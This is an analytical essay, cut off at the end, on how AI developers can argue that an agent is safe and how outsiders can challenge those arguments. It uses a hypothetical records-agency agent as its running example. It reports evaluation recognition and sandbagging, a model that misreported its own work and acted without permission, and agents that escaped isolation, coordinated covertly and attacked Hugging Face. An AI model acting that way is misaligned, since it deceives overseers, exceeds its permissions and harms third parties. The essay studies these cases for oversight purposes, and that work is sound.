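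All these figures assume independent tasks and a perfect monitor. If the monitor notices only 80% of unauthorised actions, the developer needs 37,500 clean tasks instead of 30,000. Repetition among the tasks can weaken the evidence more. Suppose engineers generate the 30,000 tasks by filling in 300 templates with different names and dates. If the agent's behaviour depends only on the template, they have run about 300 distinct tests, and a clean result only supports the claim that the agent takes unauthorised actions in at most 1 in 100 tasks.

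### Why more tests cannot remove every doubt

A result at 95% confidence means that such a clean result would be unlikely if the claim were false, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. The agency should also consider how probable the claim was before testing and whether the tests reflect real use.

Suppose 100 developers each make the same claim as the records developer, and 50 of the claims are true. Eighty of the developers, 40 with true claims and 40 with false ones, have tests that represent real use. The other 20 have tests that their agents pass however they behave in real use. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that agents never fail a test if the claim about them is true, and that the false claims are only just false.

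| Clean test tasks | True claims still standing | False claims still standing | Probability that a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 50 | about 25 | 0.67 |
| 30,000 | 50 | 12 | 0.81 |
| 46,000 | 50 | about 10.4 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 10 | 0.83 |

The ten false claims in the last row belong to developers with unrepresentative tests, and more of the same tests will never expose them. If b is the probability that the claim is true before testing, and r is the probability that the tests represent real use, the ceiling is:

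b ÷ (b + (1 − b)(1 − r))

With b at 0.5, the agency can exceed its threshold of 0.9 only if r is above about 0.89. A developer that has already run 30,000 tasks should therefore focus next on showing that those tasks resemble the agency's work.

With the agency's help, the developer could test the agent on real tasks. The agency has 10,000 tasks a month, so a three-month trial in which clerks approve every action would provide 30,000. The trial would take staff time, and the agent might behave differently once the clerks stopped checking. But the agent would be working with the agency's own files, permissions and instructions, which would remove several doubts that simulated tasks could not, however many were run.

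### OpenAI's guidelines

Developers have recently begun to write documents of this kind about their own systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

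Some of the guidelines are concrete. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers review their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in a test environment, and store transcripts of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them. Storing transcripts this way would help with the sub-claim about the monitor in the records case, since an engineer could check them for actions the monitor missed.

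However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A developer could follow all of them and still have no case about how its agent handles deeds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The process therefore includes deployment, but an agency would still want the argument for its own use of the model.

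In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the guidelines in full would be a large improvement, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. If a permission system blocked 40 attempts by the records agent to alter files and the developer counted only successful changes, its logs would show no unauthorised actions, and the agency would not know that it was relying entirely on the permission system.

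### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has tried out a similar document. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", and published the report with an internal review and another by METR.

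Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has sections on what the reports should contain, how the company may redact them and when outsiders review them. The first report, from February 2026, evaluates how far the company's systems pose certain catastrophic risks, given what Anthropic knows about their capabilities and its safeguards. In a later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judges the overall risk to be very low but higher than for earlier models, and says it will need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

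A verdict of "very low" is difficult for anyone else to use. The records agency can compare 1 in 10,000 with its losses, but it can't do the same with "very low", which also refers to a catastrophe rather than an altered deed. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for not giving a number, since nobody has run 30,000 trials of an AI catastrophe, and inventing one would be worse than saying "very low".

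When a developer sets out its argument, readers can at least find the weak steps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that this part of the February report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objects to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cites its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It thinks the survey provides little evidence about the overall risk. This objection weakens the support for Anthropic's conclusion but does not show that it is false, since the risk could still be as low as Anthropic believes.

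### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, has proposed what a case about one particular danger must contain. It is concerned with *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation argues that developers can safely continue building frontier AI only if they can confidently claim that:

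1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, just as the records developer's clean logs depend on its monitor. One of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports similarly treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of low risk, on the premise that its models probably can't deliberately undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If that premise were false, much of the other evidence would be undermined too, so the argument rests on less varied evidence than the number of separate findings suggests.

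The first claim needs evidence that most tests don't provide. Apollo Research argues elsewhere that assessing scheming will require examining not only the finished model but also intermediate versions, the training tasks, the rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model might have learned during training to hide a habit that its developers were penalising, and it would then look much the same at the end as one that never had the habit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that a small Apollo team is due to examine all four areas inside OpenAI.

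These four claims would not be enough for the records agency. An agent that merges the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction isn't subverting anybody, so all four could be true of an agent that oversteps its permissions every day. The agency should still care about them, because the developer's 30,000 clean tests are much weaker evidence if the model might be concealing what it does.

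### Evidence that developers may not have

Frontier developers have reported several problems with their own evidence, including that models sometimes recognise tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models had in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do this more consistently than researchers believe. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but admits that its measures of test recognition are imperfect, so it can't be sure how far it has succeeded.

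The UK AI Security Institute has looked for the same problem as an outside evaluator. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at a frontier AI laboratory and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. They also analysed the models' tendency and ability to distinguish tests from real deployment. Both are worth measuring because a model that never remarks on being tested may still be able to tell.

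In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI says it found no unprompted sabotage of research in any model it tested. This zero-failure result is somewhat reassuring. But the institute also tested what models do when they take over after an attempt at sabotage has begun, and it considers those results a reason for close attention. The first result doesn't show how a model will behave in that situation. It also doesn't rule out a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. A claim that such a model is safe would belong with the ten false claims that survive unlimited testing in the example above.

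OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track test recognition and to set thresholds that would block a training run. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the developer detects the recognition. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had shown more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes this and adds that the earlier model already recognised many tests, sometimes without saying so. He concludes that future models in the series will always recognise tests unless something changes. That goes beyond the evidence, because showing more signs of recognition in some tests doesn't establish that a model recognises all of them. Even so, the developer would need to show that its own tests were among those the model didn't recognise.

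Developers can also struggle to measure what a model can do. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard the figures as robust. A developer that argues its model is too weak to cause some harm needs a measurement like this. If its measurements disagree, it should base its argument on the least favourable one or explain why that one is wrong.

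A third source of evidence is the reasoning many models write out before they act. Engineers can read it for signs of bad intentions, which is one way to support Apollo's fourth claim. But OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra's in some tests. The newer model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, although the two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Thezvi expects such evaluations to become more misleading as models improve, so he regards similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse.

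OpenAI's leaders nevertheless want developers to carry the burden. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, that developers should prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set limit on capabilities. For the first limit, the proposal would focus on whether people can monitor how the model works. OpenAI has found that this gets harder as capabilities grow, so developers would have to provide the most proof when it is becoming harder to obtain. A developer acting in good faith might still fail to meet the requirement and would then have to stop.

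### A developer that could not make its own case

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal testing. thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

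Those are almost exactly the faults that would worry the records agency. The developer found them before release and acted on them, while outsiders might have needed a long time to find them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also kept its largest planned training run on hold in August to "establish more evidence of alignment", so its standards can delay or block its own plans.

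It is less clear how demanding those standards are. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it gave up a small improvement on a product it was already selling. Altman called the decision a normal part of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model with no recent predecessor to sell in its place would be a stricter test of the company's resolve.

Jain also compared the model with its predecessor, but that comparison can't establish an absolute rate. If last year's agent took 5 unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks and this year's takes 4, the developer can truthfully report progress, but its claim of at most 1 in 10,000 would still be false. The records agency should ask for the absolute rate as well as the change from the previous model.

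### Confirmation bias and the search for defeaters

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems' safety case for the Nimrod had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the case became a paperwork exercise, and BAE left open about 40% of the hazards it had identified.

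Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. AI developers face the same temptation, and are usually also under pressure to meet a launch date.

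We can't tell from the Nimrod case how much of the blame belongs to the safety-case format. People who already believed that the aircraft was safe might have written an equally careless hazard analysis under any other title. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that their authors would think about risk instead of setting out to demonstrate safety.

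John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a more thorough remedy, which is to build the argument out of defeaters, or reasons why it might be wrong. Whoever makes the case lists these reasons and then tries to eliminate them one by one. Suppose someone claims that a light will come on when she presses the switch. She might be wrong because the bulb has blown, the power is off or the switch is disconnected. Having seen the light work yesterday gives her some confidence, but checking all three gives her more, and she will know where to look if the light stays off.

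In the records case, the developer would look for defeaters in three places:

- **The claim.** The agent may already have altered files without permission for another customer. Staff could search the incident reports.
- **The evidence.** The monitor may have stopped working for part of the test. Staff could look for gaps in its logs.
- **The inference from the evidence to the claim.** The agent may have recognised the test tasks as tests. Staff could repeat some of them on live work, with clerks approving each action.

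This method makes it harder to ignore bad news, but it won't help if nobody thinks of the defeater that matters. The Nimrod's engineers could have eliminated every defeater on their list and still missed the fire if the list didn't include it. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about how OpenAI's guidelines list risks, although they do cover risks that remain. The guidelines also call for dissent, including "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why.

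It therefore matters who writes the list. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case and be able to veto the training run. OpenAI would also make the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and incident handling, and count this in their performance reviews. These are useful incentives, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants the run to succeed. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the vetoes.

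The number of defeaters eliminated also doesn't give the probability that the claim is true. If the developer reported that it had eliminated eleven out of twelve, the agency couldn't conclude that the claim was 92% likely to be true, because the remaining defeater might be a serious one, such as the monitor being unable to detect deleted files.

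## What counts as a challenge and when the developer must answer

A developer that looks for defeaters in its own case can miss an important one that an outsider might notice. Outsiders also raise objections that no evidence could satisfy, so a judge needs a way to tell which objections the developer must answer.

### A test for challenges

Michael Williams treats some beliefs as justified by default, so nobody has to answer a bare "how do you know?" about them. Janvid (2010), in *Utmaningars kunskapsteori* ("The epistemology of challenges"), asks why Williams needs default justification, since a rule requiring reasons from both sides would also exclude bare challenges. Such a rule suits disputes about AI, because the developer still has to make a case and the challenger has to say what is wrong with it.

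A judge can ask five questions about any challenge:

1. Which part of the developer's case does the challenger dispute?
2. If the challenger is right, is the claim false (rebutting) or only unsupported (undercutting)?
3. Is the challenge specific enough for an engineer to know where to look?
4. What supports it, and how much likelier is that support if the claim is false than if it is true?
5. What answer would meet it?

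The fourth question has a numerical answer in the records case. The agency gives the developer's claim a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and will rely on the agent only if the odds are better than 9 to 1. A challenge therefore changes the decision by itself if its supporting evidence is more than about 2.1 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

An example that Janvid takes from the philosopher Stewart Cohen helps with the fifth question. A couple at an airport want to know whether their plane stops in Chicago. Another passenger looks at the timetable and says that it does, but the couple object that the timetable may be out of date. Cohen thinks they are applying a stricter standard for knowledge. Janvid disagrees, because an out-of-date timetable would not meet even the original standard. The passenger can answer the objection by showing that the timetable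 is still valid or by checking the departures board. Similarly, a challenger who finds a gap in the developer's monitor has not raised the agency's threshold from 0.9 to 0.99, and the developer only has to repair or replace its support.

A rebutting challenge needs a different answer. Suppose the couple had already seen a departures board showing no stop in Chicago when they heard the passenger. Janvid argues that unless further evidence for their own view is conclusive, they also need a reason to distrust the timetable. He probably overstates this, since several independent sources could outweigh one timetable. But he is right when all the further evidence comes from the same source. If records from real use contradict a developer's tests, another 30,000 tests of the same kind will not explain why.

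### Four challenges to the records agent

| Challenge | What it disputes | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prove it" | Nothing in particular | Neither | The case the developer has already made |
| A sister model deleted files | The assumption that the developer's training keeps agents within their permissions | Undercutting | The same test, run on the records agent |
| A fault that anyone can reproduce | The claim, for one type of task | Rebutting, if such tasks are common enough | A fix and a new test, or proof that such tasks are rare |
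| A leaked incident log | The claim | Rebutting | Proof that the log is false, irrelevant or unrepresentative |

A challenger can fairly ask the developer for proof before the developer has produced any evidence, because the agency has given the developer the burden of producing it. Once the developer has produced a safety case, it can point to that and wait for an objection to something in it. The agency learns nothing from a bare demand for proof, because people make that demand about true claims as readily as about false ones.

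The sister model's failure counts as evidence, though it involves a different system. If such a failure is twice as likely when the claim about the records agent is false as when it is true, the agency's probability that the claim is true falls from 0.95 to about 0.905, which is barely high enough for the agency to keep relying on the agent. A second, independent failure of the same weight would lower the probability to about 0.83. The developer can't answer merely by saying that the other model was different if its own case relies on the training the two models share.

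As an example of a reproducible fault, suppose a challenger finds that when two owners have the same name, the agent merges their files without permission in 6 of 20 attempts. If the true rate is 30%, four tasks a month involving owners with the same name would make the developer's claim false. Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate, but even at a true rate of 12%, nine such tasks a month would be enough. Neither the challenger nor the developer knows how many of these tasks there are. The agency, as the relying party, holds that evidence and can find the number by searching its own index.

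The leaked log comes from another customer and lists 8 unauthorised actions in 20,000 tasks. An agent with the claimed rate would average 2, and would reach 8 only about one time in 900. How strongly this counts against the claim depends on how the leaker chose the log. If the developer has 100 customers and keeps a log of that size for each one every month, it has 1,200 logs a year, and even an agent with the claimed rate would probably produce at least one this bad. The developer may therefore be right that the log is unrepresentative, but only the developer can show this, by disclosing the total for all its customers.

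### Challenging without access

A challenger can obtain a leaked log only by luck. If a judge hears only specific challenges, a developer can reduce their number by publishing less, and the lack of challenges will then look like a good record.

Outsiders can sometimes use general knowledge to challenge a system. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) call people epistemically dependent on a system when they have difficulty checking its outputs independently. One of their examples is Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 saw a Soviet early-warning system report five incoming American missiles. He decided it was probably a false alarm, partly because he thought a first strike would involve more missiles and partly because he distrusted the system. He was right. But Petrov knew roughly what a real attack would look like, whereas few outsiders know what an AI developer's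 incident records should look like. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want designers to deliberately give users defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a system's outputs.

The usual reason for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has easier access to the evidence. *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* (Bodlović, 2020) lists a conflicting principle, also common, that the burden may belong with the other party when the better-informed one has a motive to hide evidence. If David is thinking of buying Luke's car, Luke knows more about it but has a motive to hide its faults, so it may be better to give the burden to David. An AI developer has both better access and a motive to hide faults. The obvious compromise is for the developer to hand over the evidence and someone else to interpret it.

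**A lower threshold for challengers without access.** A judge could accept weaker support from people who had no way to get anything stronger. Suppose 100 developers make the same claim about their agents, and 95 of the claims are true. Outsiders who query the agents find a weak warning sign for 60% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones, so they challenge 3 false claims and 19 true ones. If agencies rejected all 22 agents, they would forgo 3.8 million dollars in benefits. If they ignored the challenges, they would lose 5.4 million dollars on the 3 false claims. They would do much better to make all 22 developers answer, even at 5,000 dollars an answer, provided the answers reliably separated true claims from false ones. So a low threshold makes sense for requiring an answer, but not for a verdict against the developer, because a challenger's lack of access doesn't make weak evidence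 stronger.

**Disclosure before a verdict.** If a challenge passed the low threshold, the developer could be required to open the records that would settle it before anyone decided who was right. For the leaked log, these would be the totals for all customers. If the developer refused, the judge could draw an adverse inference about what those records contain. The main danger is that challengers will use weak complaints to search a rival's files. The judge can limit this by requiring the challenger to name in advance the record that would answer the complaint, and by opening only that record.

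**Standing challenges to a class of systems.** Some doubts apply to every agent of a certain kind, such as whether it behaves well only because it recognises tests. A judge could require each developer in the class to answer such a doubt once, without waiting for an outsider to show that it applies to a particular agent. Janvid suggests how this would work against a claim that people accept by default. The claim has no stated support to undercut, so the challenger would have to undercut its right to be accepted by default. Bodlović adds that undercutting the evidence behind a presumption only resets the discussion, so that both sides must argue. Standing challenges can cover too much and outlast the problem, so the judge should set an expiry date and state what evidence would exempt a developer.

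Disclosure before a verdict, triggered by the lower threshold, is probably the best of the three options when the doubt concerns one system. Standing challenges are better when the evidence comes from other systems, because an outsider can gather it without the developer's help.

### Cheap and endless objections

All three remedies make it easier to object, and objections cost much less to write than to answer. If each answer costs 5,000 dollars, a rival that files 40 complaints could force the developer to spend 200,000 dollars, four times what the developer spent documenting its claim.

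Fining people whose challenges fail would reduce the number of challenges, but it would mostly deter people without access to the developer's evidence, since they are the most likely to make honest mistakes. It would be better to let the developer answer each objection once, in public. Janvid says that a person whose claim has been challenged can't restore it merely by repeating her original grounds. The same should apply to challengers, so anyone who repeats an objection should have to say what was wrong with the developer's answer.

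The judge must also decide whether the agent keeps working while a challenge is unanswered. Suspending it for every open objection would let one persistent objector keep it out of use forever, but never suspending it would give the developer little reason to answer quickly. The agency could suspend the agent only when the unanswered challenges together bring its probability below 0.9. One sister-model failure would not lower it that far, but the log would unless the developer quickly produced its totals.

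### How people assign the burden

People who apply these rules can be biased against whoever speaks first. In an experiment reported in *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof* (Bailenson and Rips, 1997), 48 people read short arguments between two speakers on subjects such as abortion and college life, then said which speaker had more to do to prove his or her position. Half the versions swapped the order of the speakers. Readers gave the heavier burden to the first speaker in 58% of the arguments, although other people who saw the claims in isolation rated the two sides' claims about equally convincing. *Informal Reasoning and Burden of Proof* (Bailenson and Rips, 1996) had already reported the same bias.

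An effect of 58% against 50% is small, and neither speaker in these arguments had evidence the other lacked. But in disputes about AI it is often unclear who spoke first. Someone who starts with the developer's published claim may feel the developer has more to prove, while someone who starts with a news story about a complaint may feel the critic does. A purchasing committee can avoid this by writing down who has the burden of proof before reading anything from either side.

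People also differ in how well they recognise a proper answer. In *Individual differences in distinguishing licit from illicit ways of discharging the burden*, Ricco (2011) presented college students with four kinds of reply to a challenge. The students accepted some as legitimate defences, rejected others, and drew a subtle distinction between two ways of using a counter-challenge as a defence. Those who knew more about the norms of good argument were among the better judges. A developer can easily reply "show us a failure, then", and some members of a committee may accept this even when it leaves the original challenge unanswered.

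### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law, SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI had announced that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for a launch. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

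OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and was confident that it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project's factual starting point is well supported. The disputed safeguards concern the model's use inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, admits that the company's internal monitoring was not adequate for this kind of safeguards report. Whether OpenAI broke its own rules therefore depends on what the framework required and whether the model had long-range autonomy.

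Outsiders could argue about the wording on equal terms because the framework is public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. An outside summary from before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is better evidence because its author had no complaint to support. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably". So the wording left some room for doubt, though the Midas Project's reading seems to have been the natural one.

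The Midas Project raised an undercutting challenge on autonomy. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the new model lacked that ability. OpenAI cited proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, but it admits in the system card that it has no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy. Citing the proxies again therefore doesn't answer the objection that they are only proxies. The card also reports that a US government testing centre observed the model still finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Government experts were directing that work, so it doesn't establish long-range autonomy, but it is a reason to look further.

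OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It rated the model High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. It also had no robust test of autonomy, but concluded that the safeguards weren't necessary because the model hadn't demonstrated autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

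The complaint easily passes the test for a challenge. It was specific and relied on public documents, and OpenAI could have answered it with either a robust test of autonomy or the safeguards themselves. OpenAI responded, but nobody had the job of deciding whether the response was good enough. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a model's release. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), but the office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Five months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

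### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune's coverage of it, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a security test. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" the next day, as the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

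Hugging Face therefore reported the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. Hugging Face could see what had happened to its systems, but OpenAI held the records of what the agents had been doing. Between 16 and 20 July, an outsider would have struggled to turn the attack into a specific challenge to OpenAI. A standing challenge could have helped by obliging every developer running such tests to check its logs whenever someone reported an unexplained intrusion. Outsiders would then not have had to guess which company was responsible.

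OpenAI had the evidence but was slow to use it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, then investigated inside OpenAI. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

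Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the investigators initially had only two days on site, and six in all. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These limits probably matter more for the finding about motive than for the number of messages, since counting messages takes less judgement than working out what hundreds of agents were trying to do. The investigation was still far more informative than anything outsiders could have done with public material, and OpenAI later agreed to longer assessments by METR and others.

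OpenAI accepted much of the general point. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes the company calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can get around technical controls if safeguards are inadequate. A developer that says this about capable agents in general can hardly object if customers ask how its next agent is different.

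Outsiders still depended on what OpenAI chose to tell them. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed further breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered. California's November lawsuit alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR says this is more than OpenAI had made public or outsiders had discovered. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks, but a critic in September still could not have cited most of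 them.

The incident gives the records agency less reason to be reassured by a common statement from developers, that they know of no unauthorised actions by their agents. OpenAI could truthfully have said the same about the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. The agency should ask who reads the agent's logs and how soon. The developer could answer by planting an unauthorised action without telling the monitoring staff, and reporting how long they took to find it.

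## Giving outsiders access to the developer's evidence

The developer could plant an unauthorised action, time its monitoring staff's response and publish the result, but the agency would still be taking the developer's word for it. Someone outside the company has to see the evidence. Courts have handled requests for such access for years, and in late 2026 two frontier developers began granting it to outside evaluators by agreement.

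### How requests for evidence become circular

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* studies lawsuits over AI and older automated systems. The seven sources of evidence asymmetry it identifies include expertise, computing power and infrastructure, as well as models, data, documentation and logs. A challenger who wins a copy of a model gains very little if they can't afford to run it or have nobody who can interpret the results.

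Companies resist requests for evidence by arguing that the person asking hasn't shown why she needs it, and that trade secrecy, users' privacy or cost justifies withholding it regardless of her need. Together, these arguments create what the paper calls a "Catch-22", in which she must explain why the evidence matters before the company has to show her any, but can't do so until she has seen some of it. The paper calls the result the "privatization of proof".

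Suppose a citizen finds that her title to a house has disappeared from the records agency's files. She sues the agency and asks for the logs of the AI agent it uses. The developer replies that she hasn't shown that the agent, rather than a clerk, made the change, but the logs are what would show this. The logs are also harder for her to get because the agency bought the agent from the developer, which isn't a party to her lawsuit, and courts give non-parties stronger protection against demands for evidence.

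The agency might also say that the agent is irrelevant because a clerk made the final decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, the immigration authorities described the program Chinook 3+ as merely a user interface for officers who decided visa applications themselves. But the program could display an algorithm's risk score, and it let officers pick their grounds for refusal from a prepared list.

The paper's best evidence comes from court cases about TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to analyse DNA. In a 2015 California case, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, the defendant wanted the source code. The court refused, partly because patents and articles already described the program's method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access to the code. The defence could cite FST, a similar program whose code a federal court had already ordered its owner to produce. An audit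 of that code had found that FST ignored some of the less informative DNA locations, which nobody could have learned from the published method. Leaving them out turned out to exaggerate the likelihood of guilt. The *Pickett* court also noted that TrueAllele's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it.

Courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings the paper found. Those cases concern one DNA program, and some refusals may have been right, so the figure can't predict how often challengers would fail to get evidence about a frontier model. *Pickett* supports the complaint about circularity more directly. The defendant had a good reason to ask for TrueAllele's code largely because someone had already examined the code of a similar program.

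### Replacing one kind of access with another

The paper argues that access is "fungible", meaning that one kind can often replace another, so a developer's refusal to provide one kind need not prevent outside scrutiny. Someone who can't examine a model's internals might learn as much by querying the model, given enough computing power and the logs of real use. The developer could then withhold what it considers most secret.

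In the records case, suppose a challenger doubts that the developer's monitor catches every unauthorised action. She asks for the monitor's source code, and the developer refuses. The developer could instead let her plant 300 unauthorised actions of her choice in a test copy of the agency's system. If the monitor missed 1 in 100 such actions, it would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of catching all 300. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that it catches at least 99% of the kinds of action she planted, and she wouldn't need to read any code.

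Substitute access is better for measuring a weakness she already suspects than for finding one she hasn't thought of. If the monitor ignores deletions made through the backup tool, and she never plants one, the 300 successes won't reveal that gap. An engineer reading the code might notice it in an afternoon, much as the auditors noticed what FST left out.

The paper also proposes a three-part test for judges settling these disputes before trial. The test builds on the existing legal ideas of relevance, proportionality and necessity, and judges applying it would consider reasonable alternatives to the access requested. The legal claim can set a baseline for how much access is appropriate. This is a promising way out of the circle, because a judge can work out what evidence a claim depends on before anyone has seen it.

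In the records agency case, the citizen would need the logs for her own file from the days when her title disappeared. A challenger disputing the "at most 1 in 10,000" claim would need total counts and a random sample of logs from real use. Neither obviously needs the model's internals. Someone claiming that the developer had trained its agent to hide mistakes would need training records, which are much more sensitive. The judge would still have to know whether alternative evidence was as informative as the original, and many judges would need independent experts to tell them.

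### Why evaluators want to work inside developers

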